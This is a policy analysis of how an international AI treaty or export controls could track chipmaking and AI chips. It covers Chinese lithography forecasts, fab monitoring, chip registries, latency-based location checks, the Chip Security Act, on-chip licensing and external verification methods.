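### When China might have its own lithography machines

A Chinese fab that depends on ASML's lithography machines appears in the company's sales and service records, but one that uses Chinese machines would not. Progress in Chinese lithography could therefore make fabs harder to monitor as well as increase chip output.

In July 2026, news emerged that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines. According to 段, in *中國國產DUV正式量產！艾司摩爾霸主地位不保？*, the company aimed to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, while ASML could make about 130 in 2026.

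A month before this news, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) suggested the mid-2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when Chinese immersion DUV machines would make 7 nm chips in large commercial volumes. Delivering a machine is only the start of that process, so ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) was premature in presenting the forecast as already overtaken. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an older Chinese toolmaker, reportedly introduced an immersion machine in 2023, but Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* found no evidence that any chipmaker had adopted it for mass production.

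Twenty-five machines is still a substantial number for making AI chips. One of ASML's older immersion models can expose 275 wafers an hour, which comes to about 158,000 exposures a month if it runs 80% of the time. If a 7 nm wafer needs fifty exposures, one machine can handle around 3,200 wafers a month, and twenty-five could cover the whole planned increase of 80,000. Aishengna's first machines will surely be slower and less accurate, but their makers could make a difference with far fewer sales than ASML.

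EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a light source of more than 15 watts, but a commercial machine needs about 500, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. If throughput depended only on power, a machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour at 500 watts would expose about five at 15 watts.

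The forecasts vary partly because people are predicting different events:

| Forecast by | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s | Large-scale production at 5 nm or better in the late 2030s |
| UBS, an investment bank | Mass production of machines in two to five years | |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
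| Sources close to the Shenzhen project | | Chips by 2030 (the official target is 2028) |
| South Korean experts | | No viable machine within a decade |

Patel could be right without contradicting Low and colleagues. ASML shipped its first pre-commercial EUV tools in 2006, and commercial production with EUV started in 2019. If the Shenzhen prototype was at about the stage ASML had reached in 2006, and China also took thirteen years from there, it would start commercial production with EUV in 2038.

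China could go faster, since its engineers know which approach worked and it can hire people who helped build it. Huang expects China to have advanced lithography by 2030, but he has been trying to persuade Washington to let him sell more chips there. Tom's Hardware considers him too optimistic in *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, told The Korea Herald that China may be using its announcements to show that export restrictions are pointless, so that other governments will lift them. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for when China will have EUV on a commercial scale, but it could come much earlier or later.

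### How equipment controls work, and where they leak

The most important chipmaking machines come from companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Each government decides which machines its companies may export and to whom. American export rules also apply to some foreign machines that contain American technology. In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from sending an EUV machine to China, and no EUV machine has gone there since.

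DUV controls came later and have more gaps. According to Low and colleagues, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, before new rules blocked many of the advanced models. Chinese companies can still buy one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, for some fabs. China still accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (2026). This gap is serious because multipatterning lets a machine that officials consider suitable for older chips make 7 nm ones, if its owner accepts the extra cost.

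Rules that depend on the buyer are also hard to enforce, because a fab can legally import a machine for 28 nm chips and then use it for something else, or pass wafers to a blacklisted neighbour. SemiAnalysis suspected the two plants joined by a bridge of passing wafers in this way.

The machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. The United States has barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs since 2022, but ASML has many employees of other nationalities. Tom's Hardware reports that the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, and would also ban servicing the machines they already have. A servicing ban could have a large effect, since Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a source as saying that most Chinese production lines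 still use machines from ASML or Nikon. But owners with plenty of machines can strip some for parts, so a ban would probably reduce output gradually instead of ending it.

Each tightening of the rules takes months or years, and buyers use that time to build stockpiles. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. That would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, but it would last only four months at the rate of the expansion described above.

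Knowledge leaks too, and nobody can get it back. No export licence covers what a former ASML engineer remembers.

### Do the controls delay an independent supply chain or speed it up?

In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because this leaves fewer factories to monitor and makes new chips easier to track. At a minimum, he would let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with a future verification scheme.

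Others argue that controls have given China a reason to build a second supply chain. American Affairs calls the American "choke point" strategy a failure because Chinese officials and companies responded so forcefully. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes observers who say the move to Chinese chips is now irreversible whatever the United States does, though Beijing would also like Washington to believe this.

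Decent evidence suggests that the controls created demand for Chinese chips. In a June survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, companies planned to spend 46% of their AI accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%, Tom's Hardware reports. SMIC's Chinese customers can't go to TSMC for advanced AI chips, so SMIC can raise prices and invest the profits. Its record revenue is weaker evidence, because its co-chief executive said the surge came mostly from other chips used in AI equipment, such as power-management parts, and not from AI processors.

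When the United States stops Nvidia from selling chips to China, Huawei gains customers, but when the Netherlands stops ASML from selling chipmaking machines there, Huawei's supplier struggles to serve those customers. A government that wanted to delay a Chinese supply chain could therefore loosen the chip controls and tighten the machine controls. The H200 licences were something like an attempt to loosen the chip controls, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, which suggests that they now want independence for its own sake.

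China was already pursuing technological independence before the controls. The government founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment in 2002 and published a plan for self-sufficiency in 2015. So the controls probably increased the effort and reduced what it could achieve in the short run. After seven years without EUV, SMIC still uses a process that TSMC introduced in 2018, which is a success if the goal was delay. The drawback may appear in the 2030s, if China ends up with toolmakers that no foreign government can influence.

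A second supply chain in China would mean extra work for inspectors if China joined the scheme, but would defeat any attempt at a global halt if it didn't.

### Known fabs, inside and outside

The claim that tracking every fab is infeasible conflates three different problems: tracking fabs whose owners cooperate, fabs whose owners refuse and fabs nobody knows about.

If China joined a treaty, inspectors could monitor SMIC much as they would monitor TSMC. They would also have to cover CXMT and Chinese toolmakers, perhaps a dozen or two extra sites. The obstacle would be getting China's consent. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but he expects trouble over military sites that contain AI chips. Having its own toolmakers would also make it easier for China to leave the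 treaty, because its fabs could keep running without foreign parts.

If China stayed out, everyone would still know where SMIC's fabs were, and analysts could estimate their output from satellite images, electricity use and the number of machines inside, but they couldn't stop production. A fab that made only AI dies, at 20,000 wafers a month, would produce enough dies for the equivalent of sixteen H100s about every three minutes. Sixteen H100s is the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Members could deny the country equipment, memory and foreign chips, and threaten sanctions. Barnett thinks such pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few non-complying states, but that tracking could become infeasible if they had enough hardware. Cutting off supplies could work very well against a small country with no chip-equipment makers of its own, but it is hard to see it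 working against China.

Unmonitored fabs would defeat a halt that China didn't join, but they hardly matter to export controls, which never depended on access to SMIC.

### Secret fabs

Koopmanschap and Barten think a frontier fab is too big and complex to hide today. They expect that to change as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. A cheater who needed fewer chips could use a smaller and simpler fab.

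The chips for a 10^24 FLOP training run lasting ninety days would take only about two wafers at 5 nm or 25 at 28 nm. A factory much smaller than TSMC's could make that many. Research centres such as imec in Belgium already process small numbers of very advanced wafers.

They are less convincing about complexity, at least if the cheater wants modern chips. Making two wafers takes nearly as many kinds of machine as making twenty thousand. A fab needs equipment for printing, etching, depositing thin films, implanting atoms, cleaning and measuring, plus very pure water and gases and a few hundred people who know how to use them. A lower threshold means the cheater needs fewer machines of each kind, but nearly as many kinds. It helps the cheater more by making older processes good enough, since a 28 nm fab is simpler and many more engineers know how to run one.

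A small fab could also get by with equipment that no business would accept. If the rest of the machine with the 15-watt light source worked, which is a very generous assumption, it could support about 200 wafers a month at five wafers an hour and 14 exposures per wafer. That output would be useless to TSMC, but it would give a government secretly breaking a treaty thousands of large dies a month. This is one reason to be careful about using forecasts of "commercial" EUV to estimate when a state could make a few chips at any cost.

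How easily a country can hide a fab depends heavily on who makes its tools. ASML knows where it installed its lithography machines, so a plan like Shavit's can start from its deliveries. Once Aishengna is making twenty machines a year, treaty members would also have to trust or inspect Aishengna. A state can keep a big lithography project out of the news for a while. The Shenzhen laboratory's team had finished its prototype by early 2025, but the public learned of it only that December. Intelligence agencies may have known much earlier, though, and a prototype is easier to hide than a working fab.

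Koopmanschap and Barten argue more convincingly that hidden data centres would become a problem before covert fabs, because a fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Someone who wanted 130 H100s would surely try to hide existing ones before building a fab. That seems right for the first few years of a treaty. Over decades, though, hidden chips would fail and become outdated, and a secret fab could replace them, so inspectors would have to keep looking for fabs even if they had found most of the old chips.

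A government might find it cheaper to run AI wafers through a declared fab for car chips, where the machines, chemicals and staff already have an innocent explanation, than to build a secret fab. Inspectors therefore need to visit the fabs on their list even when the owners say they make no AI chips.

### Making chips without a large fab

Barnett also considers whether a new method could make AI chips without today's enormous factories. If such a method spread, monitoring a few dozen plants would no longer cover the supply. He calls the idea speculative and unlikely soon, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have historically taken decades to mature.

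He names no candidate, but electron beams suggest what one might look like. Mask makers already use machines that draw a pattern directly with hundreds of thousands of tiny beams. These machines need no mask, so inspectors would have none to check, but they are extremely slow. A mask takes around ten hours, and a wafer has about five times the area, so one layer on one wafer would take about fifty hours. Drawing the twenty finest layers would take about six weeks.

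Nobody could supply a chip market at that speed, but one machine could print two wafers in about three months, enough for the 130 H100s in the earlier example. Electron beams would replace only the printing, so the rest of the fab would still be needed. Barnett's scenario requires a comparable change in every other step, so it is worth watching but isn't a reason to give up on monitoring now. A treaty could add electron-beam machines to its list of registered equipment with little extra effort.

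### Who has to take part

Denying chips to a rival requires the fewest participating countries. The United States needs the Netherlands and Japan for chipmaking machines, Taiwan for processors and packaging, and South Korea for memory. If one of them stopped cooperating, the controls would lose much of their effect.

A cap on training runs requires cooperation from the United States, China and the places that make advanced chips, while a halt requires it from nearly every country. About ten countries, including Germany, France, Israel, Ireland and Singapore, have fabs with 28 nm or newer processes, and all of them would have to accept inspectors. Barnett thinks the United States and China could still build such a regime if each brought in its allies. He warns that this would get harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries were clearly aligned with either power.

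Taiwan is the one participant that none of these schemes can replace in the near future, and it has the most awkward legal position. China does not recognise it as a state and would object to it signing a treaty. Taiwan has not been a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency since the early 1970s, but the agency has inspected its nuclear facilities for decades under an agreement that also involves the United States. A chip inspectorate could copy that arrangement.

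Taiwan's government would still need a reason to agree. Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection, because it gives other countries a stake in preventing a Chinese attack. Halting AI chip production would weaken that protection, and a treaty led by the United States and China would give China a say over Taiwan's most valuable industry. Taiwan could reasonably ask for security guarantees in return, but China would be unlikely to accept them.

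A war over Taiwan would probably end the scheme. Barnett expects that direct conflict between the United States and China would rule out negotiations on mutual verification and push both sides to develop AI faster. The war could also stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips overnight. That would slow AI development for a time, but governments would then have strong reason to build fabs at home, and the resulting supply chain would be much harder to monitor than today's.

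## Following chips from different makers after they leave the factory

Factory records show who first received an AI chip. The chip then works for several years, during which its owner can sell it, move it to another building or send it abroad, so anyone who wants to know where it is has to keep tracking it.

The best-known tools for tracking chips come from Nvidia and work only on Nvidia's GPUs. That is a serious limitation if DIGITIMES is right that two-thirds of AI chips shipped in 2027 will come from other companies. Methods that rely on serial numbers, cameras or the speed of light carry over easily to other chips, but others rely on features inside the chip, which each designer has to build separately.

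### A registry for every maker's chips

A chip registry stays accurate only if people report each change:

1. The manufacturer creates an entry when a finished chip passes its last test, giving the serial number, the type of chip and its first destination.
2. The buyer confirms delivery and becomes the registered owner at a named site.
3. An owner who wants to sell or move the chip files a transfer notice, and stays responsible until the new owner or site confirms receipt.
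4. When a chip breaks, its owner hands it over for destruction. Officials close the entry only after an inspector has certified that the chip is gone.

A registry doesn't depend on how a chip calculates, so it can list a TPU as easily as an H100. But each entry has to begin at the factory rather than at the first sale, because Google keeps most of the TPUs it designs. Each entry also needs to include computing capacity, since one Cerebras wafer can do more computation than a thousand small chips.

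A registry contains only what people report, so an owner can send a chip to another country and leave the entry unchanged. To catch this, officials have to visit the site or use the chip itself to verify its location.

### Checking location by reply time

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, wants data centres to prove that their chips are present by having the chips answer cryptographic challenges, as S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes. A location check of this kind works as follows:

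1. During manufacturing, the maker stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip. It keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A correct one shows that the reply came from a device holding that key. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
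5. The server converts the reply time into a maximum distance.

No signal travels faster than light, and the signal has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia after 4 milliseconds. Light travels 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.004 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which would lower the limit to 400 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would use the higher figure because radio links are faster than fibre. The chip cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

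A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 kilometres of the server, an area that includes both Singapore and most of China. The reply might be slow because the chip is in the wrong country or because the network is busy. Delays can make a chip seem further away but never closer, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is where it should be but poor at proving that it isn't. More servers close to the approved sites would reduce the number of unclear results.

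Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not reply. If 3% of 100,000 registered chips broke each year, about 3,000 would stop replying, or eight a day. A few hundred smuggled chips could look much the same at first. Officials would have to require owners to explain each missing reply within a set time and produce the broken chip, which is another reason for certified destruction.

The check also depends on keeping the private key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted the key could report a false location.

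### What carries over to other chips

The distance formula is the same for a GPU, a TPU or a photonic chip, but the key and the software that uses it differ between designs and sometimes between generations.

Nvidia's own service, Fleet Intelligence, covers the company's three latest generations of data-centre chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The A100 is too old to be covered. Nvidia writes that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support attestation within the service. Attestation checks whether anyone has altered a chip. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result, and a server compares the result with the values the maker expects.

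Intel runs a separate attestation service that supports the H100, but it validates GPU architectures one at a time. New products also complicate attestation. Nvidia first built it for single Hopper chips and now has to extend it to racks containing dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches, according to the description of a Confidential Computing Summit talk (2026).

Other chipmakers can build equivalent tracking systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the location of its TPUs across its data centres to protect them against theft, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Google's trust in its own system would not be enough for a foreign government, which would want its own experts to review the design. Those experts would have to repeat much of that work for Amazon, Huawei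 and any start-up with a new chip.

A shared component could reduce the work. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have backed Caliptra, an open design for the small part of a chip that stores its keys and checks its firmware. If every maker used it, reviewers could study that part once, though they would still have to check how each company connected it to the rest of the chip.

### Nvidia's position

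Nvidia has become more willing to help locate its chips, at least in public. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence as optional software that customers would install themselves, mainly to monitor temperature, power use and faults. In the same announcement, it denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

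Nvidia was apparently more positive in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Still, independent experts had also told Reuters that the technology was feasible, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s.

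On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The service estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

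That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for recent Nvidia chips. It is less clear how well they work against a customer who wants to hide something. The 100,000 GPUs are few compared with the four quarters of Nvidia shipments, which contained enough dies for roughly three million B200s, and their owners installed the software voluntarily. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

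### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory for exports. The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the House's annual defence bill. Senate negotiators put it into their version in July, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. By 3 December the final package included the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, the latter with minimal changes according to Eastland's sources, but neither house had yet voted.

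Huizenga's text would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It allows several kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that officials trust, that it still controls all of its chips
- location checks by reply time, using software or firmware
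- any other method that officials find convincing

Officials could choose different mechanisms for different regions or companies, so the law would not necessarily make any chip report its location. This flexibility helps with unfamiliar designs, because the maker of a chip with no suitable key could rely on audits. Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, the law covers the chips in 3A090 and their close equivalents, so it would often apply to a new accelerator immediately.

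That may be the only option for some chips. Huizenga's text would bar officials from using the Act to require physical changes to a chip for location checks, a kill switch, or geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area). The duties would fall on chip designers, and TSMC would not have to add anything to the chips it makes for them.

The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on the options, 270 to propose regulations and a year to finish them. It could also require companies to report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country, after allowing time for repairs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the 2025 original and finds that the main deadline doubled from 180 days. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes.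 Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that audits only have to be "periodic", because owners who know the date can prepare. Commerce could solve that by making the audits' timing random.

Another provision would let officials keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This would be a partial chip registry, but the text makes it optional. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because the records could later help verify a treaty.

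### Chips that an export law misses

The Act would exclude every chip inside the United States. If Google shipped TPUs to its own data centre in Finland, it could probably comply by certifying that it still controlled them. The TPUs in its American data centres would need no mechanism, and neither would the Amazon Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs that American companies use in the United States.

It also wouldn't help with chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes for Chinese customers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman. The new requirement would mostly not apply to chips already abroad until someone moved or resold them, although officials could ask about their location.

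General-purpose processors are also excluded, including those like the ones Japanese researchers used to train Fugaku-LLM. These gaps are tolerable in a law against smuggling Nvidia chips to China, but they would be disastrous under a global halt, which would have to cover American data centres first.

### Features that count or limit a chip's work

Enforcing a cap on training requires information about how chips are used, which their location does not show. Some proposals would collect this information inside the chip.

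The cheapest approach would use counters that already exist. An H100 records its operations, memory accesses, traffic with other chips and power consumption. Engineers designed these counters to help find faults and improve performance, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for measuring use. They might be good enough for domestic rules if cloud companies cooperate.

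Offline licensing gives each chip an allowance of operations that shrinks as it works, and the chip stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. To continue, the owner needs a new licence signed by the regulator, which can arrive as a file, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a licence for 10^21 operations would keep an H100 running for about twelve days. A developer would need a thousand such licences to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator could cap a training run by issuing fewer. A smuggled chip would also stop or slow down once its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

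The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small licence-checking blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

The most ambitious design, by Petrie and colleagues, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which could count operations, save samples of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. Governments could later agree on new rules and install them as software. Ansari notes that nobody has measured how much FlexHEG would slow the AI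 chip.

FlexHEG also shows why such features are hard to transfer between makers. The second processor has to handle the AI chip's links, which differ between Nvidia, Google and Cerebras. It also has to interpret the chip's instructions, and an operation counter for a GPU would make little sense on an analogue chip. Each version would need its own engineering and security review.

These features are far from ready. Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites a 2025 assessment that found no working prototypes. If work began in January 2027, the lead times Ansari cites would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035, only a few years before China might have commercial-scale EUV.

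*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG, suggesting that engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Retrofitting would avoid the wait for old chips to wear out, but technicians would have to visit millions of machines and would need a different device for each major chip design.

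### Checks from outside the chip

Inspectors can learn a lot without relying on the chip itself. The table lists the main methods, with readiness ratings from Ansari and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| Method | What it can show | What changes with the chip design | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | How to recognise the chip | Usable now, given access |
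| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Very little | Usable now |
| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Operations per unit of energy | Usable now for rough estimates |
| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training | The patterns to look for | Usable with cooperative owners |
| Network limits | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train together | Which links belong inside a group | Small changes to existing equipment |
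| Rerunning declared work | Whether the chips did what their owner declared | The kind of chip needed to repeat the work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

**Inspections** are the most adaptable method. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. Inspectors who check 300 entries at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 are missing, the chance falls to 39%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,700 entries to get back to 95%. For a strict treaty, it would be simpler to count every chip once and then use seals and cameras to check that none leave.

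Power use is easy to measure but hard to interpret. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or an average of 150 kilowatts. An inspector can't tell from such a reading how much computing took place without also knowing the chip, because newer chips do far more computing with the same energy. In a large data centre, 130 H100s drawing 91 kilowatts would be a tiny part of the total power use.

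**Workload classification** combines power with other signals, such as network traffic and memory use. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. That accuracy could still produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the classifier labeled 95% of both kinds correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against owners who try to disguise their work, and a new chip design would change the signals they rely on.

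**Network limits** are meant to make large-scale training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Suppose the outside link carries 100 megabits a second. A group generating 100,000 tokens a second for users, at about four bytes each, would need only about 3 megabits a second. But groups training a 70-billion-parameter model together would have to exchange at least 140 gigabytes of updates at a time, which would take about three hours per exchange, or three and a half years for ten thousand exchanges.

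This works for any maker's chips, as long as inspectors know which cables belong inside a group. With Cerebras's system, the cabinets that store the parameters would also have to be inside the group. But training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the limit. A group of 128 H100s could also reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold in Scher and colleagues' treaty by itself in about ninety days, so that treaty would need much smaller groups.

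**Rerunning declared work** can show more. The developer records what its chips did and saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The verifier picks a stretch of the record, loads the copy saved at the start of it and repeats the calculation. If the declaration was honest, the result should closely match the next saved copy. It may not match exactly, because different chips can round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Ideally, the verifier would therefore use the same kind of chip as the developer. For example, a trusted data centre of H100s would be poorly suited to checking work done on TPUs.

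A lower compute cap also makes verification much harder, whoever designed the chips, because the verifier has to account for more of the chips' time. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so under a 10^24 FLOP cap its owner would have to explain more than 96% of them to rule out a violation. Under a 10^26 FLOP cap, the site could not break the rule in a month even if the owner explained none of them.

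*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to combine such methods to check compliance with rules for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, which record network traffic or take physical measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The built-in features could provide signed records of a chip's work, the separate devices could expose activity missing from those records, and employees could reveal a project that the equipment did not detect.

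With several layers of verification, one layer may catch a violation that another misses. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Real layers are less independent, because a government that controls the building, the equipment and the employees' families might weaken several at once. The layers least affected by chip design also rely most on access and on people's willingness to talk. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with a layered system, but they warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them.

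### Security, cost and foreign distrust

Chip companies object that a tracking feature could become a security weakness. In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, compared kill switches in GPUs to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The comparison is a good argument against remote shutdown and, to some extent, against licensing. If an attacker found a way to block licences, a large share of the world's AI chips might stop at once, and more chips would be at risk if every maker used the same component.

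A location check is much less dangerous because it doesn't need the ability to stop the chip. Huizenga's text also rules out mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on customers' machines, and says the program can read data but not change settings.

Privacy depends on how much the mechanism reports. A reply time reveals an approximate location and little else. Detailed records of power use and activity could reveal when a company is training a new model, and an inspector inside the building might learn even more. Under Huizenga's text, officials must be flexible in countries whose laws restrict the export of data.

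Location checks seem to cost little, since Fleet Intelligence is free, but complying with them also takes time. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that vetted customers now face another layer of checks. He would still adopt the software if it helped them get chips. Trade associations want proof that location checks work at global scale before they are required by law, and the CAIS Action Fund replies that nobody can provide that proof without deploying them.

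Foreign distrust is the most serious of these objections. In July 2025, soon after Washington said it would license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor. Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so they may have had other reasons to discourage purchases, but the American proposals gave them a convenient argument.

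Townhall warns that customers elsewhere may react in the same way. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. The precedent is relevant, but those rules restricted sales, whereas a location check could make them easier. Huizenga's text would require officials to consider whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries, and would let them waive the requirements if foreign competitors that don't face them became a serious threat. Chinese distrust does little harm for chips that Washington won't sell to China anyway, so the opinions of buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia matter more.

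A treaty would also need China's trust, but Beijing would not accept Nvidia's assurances about its own chips, just as Washington would not accept Huawei's. Ansari suggests aiming for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, since no device can prevent it completely. Monitoring equipment outside the chip has an advantage because the two governments could design it together. They could build several identical copies, then randomly choose which to install and which each side could take home and dismantle.

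## Finding the chips nobody has declared

Even if inspectors tracked every new AI chip from now on, they would still have to find the chips already in use. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding ones that manufacturers have already sold. If he is right, the objection about new chips concerns the easier part of the problem.

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the total, so old chips still matter as factories turn out new ones. Suppose 100,000 H100s are missing from a world stock of 20 million, or 0.5%. If the stock grows to 100 million and inspectors track every addition, the missing share drops to 0.1%, but the missing chips could still train a forbidden model just as quickly. Chips wear out, but at a failure rate of 3% a year, about 74,000 of the 100,000 would still work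 after ten years.

### Three tasks, and how far the third has got

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware treaty into three tasks:

- keeping declared chips from breaking the rules
- bringing every new chip under monitoring
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared

They expect the third to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. If either of the other two fails, a government can, as a crude last resort, cut the power to a declared data centre or halt production at a known fab, but it can't switch off a cluster it hasn't found. However, if monitors catch every new chip, the search for hidden ones only has to succeed once, when the treaty begins. Few proposals cover the search in much depth. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, including the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no method for it.

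Using public information, researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but have identified the buildings for only about three million, or 15% of the total. They write "chips" but probably mean H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, which produced the underlying data, finds buildings through permits, company documents and satellite images. It has only looked for large ones, so a wider search could locate more than 15% of the chips.

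That leaves 4.5 million chips without a named owner. About 1.1 million are Chinese-owned, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

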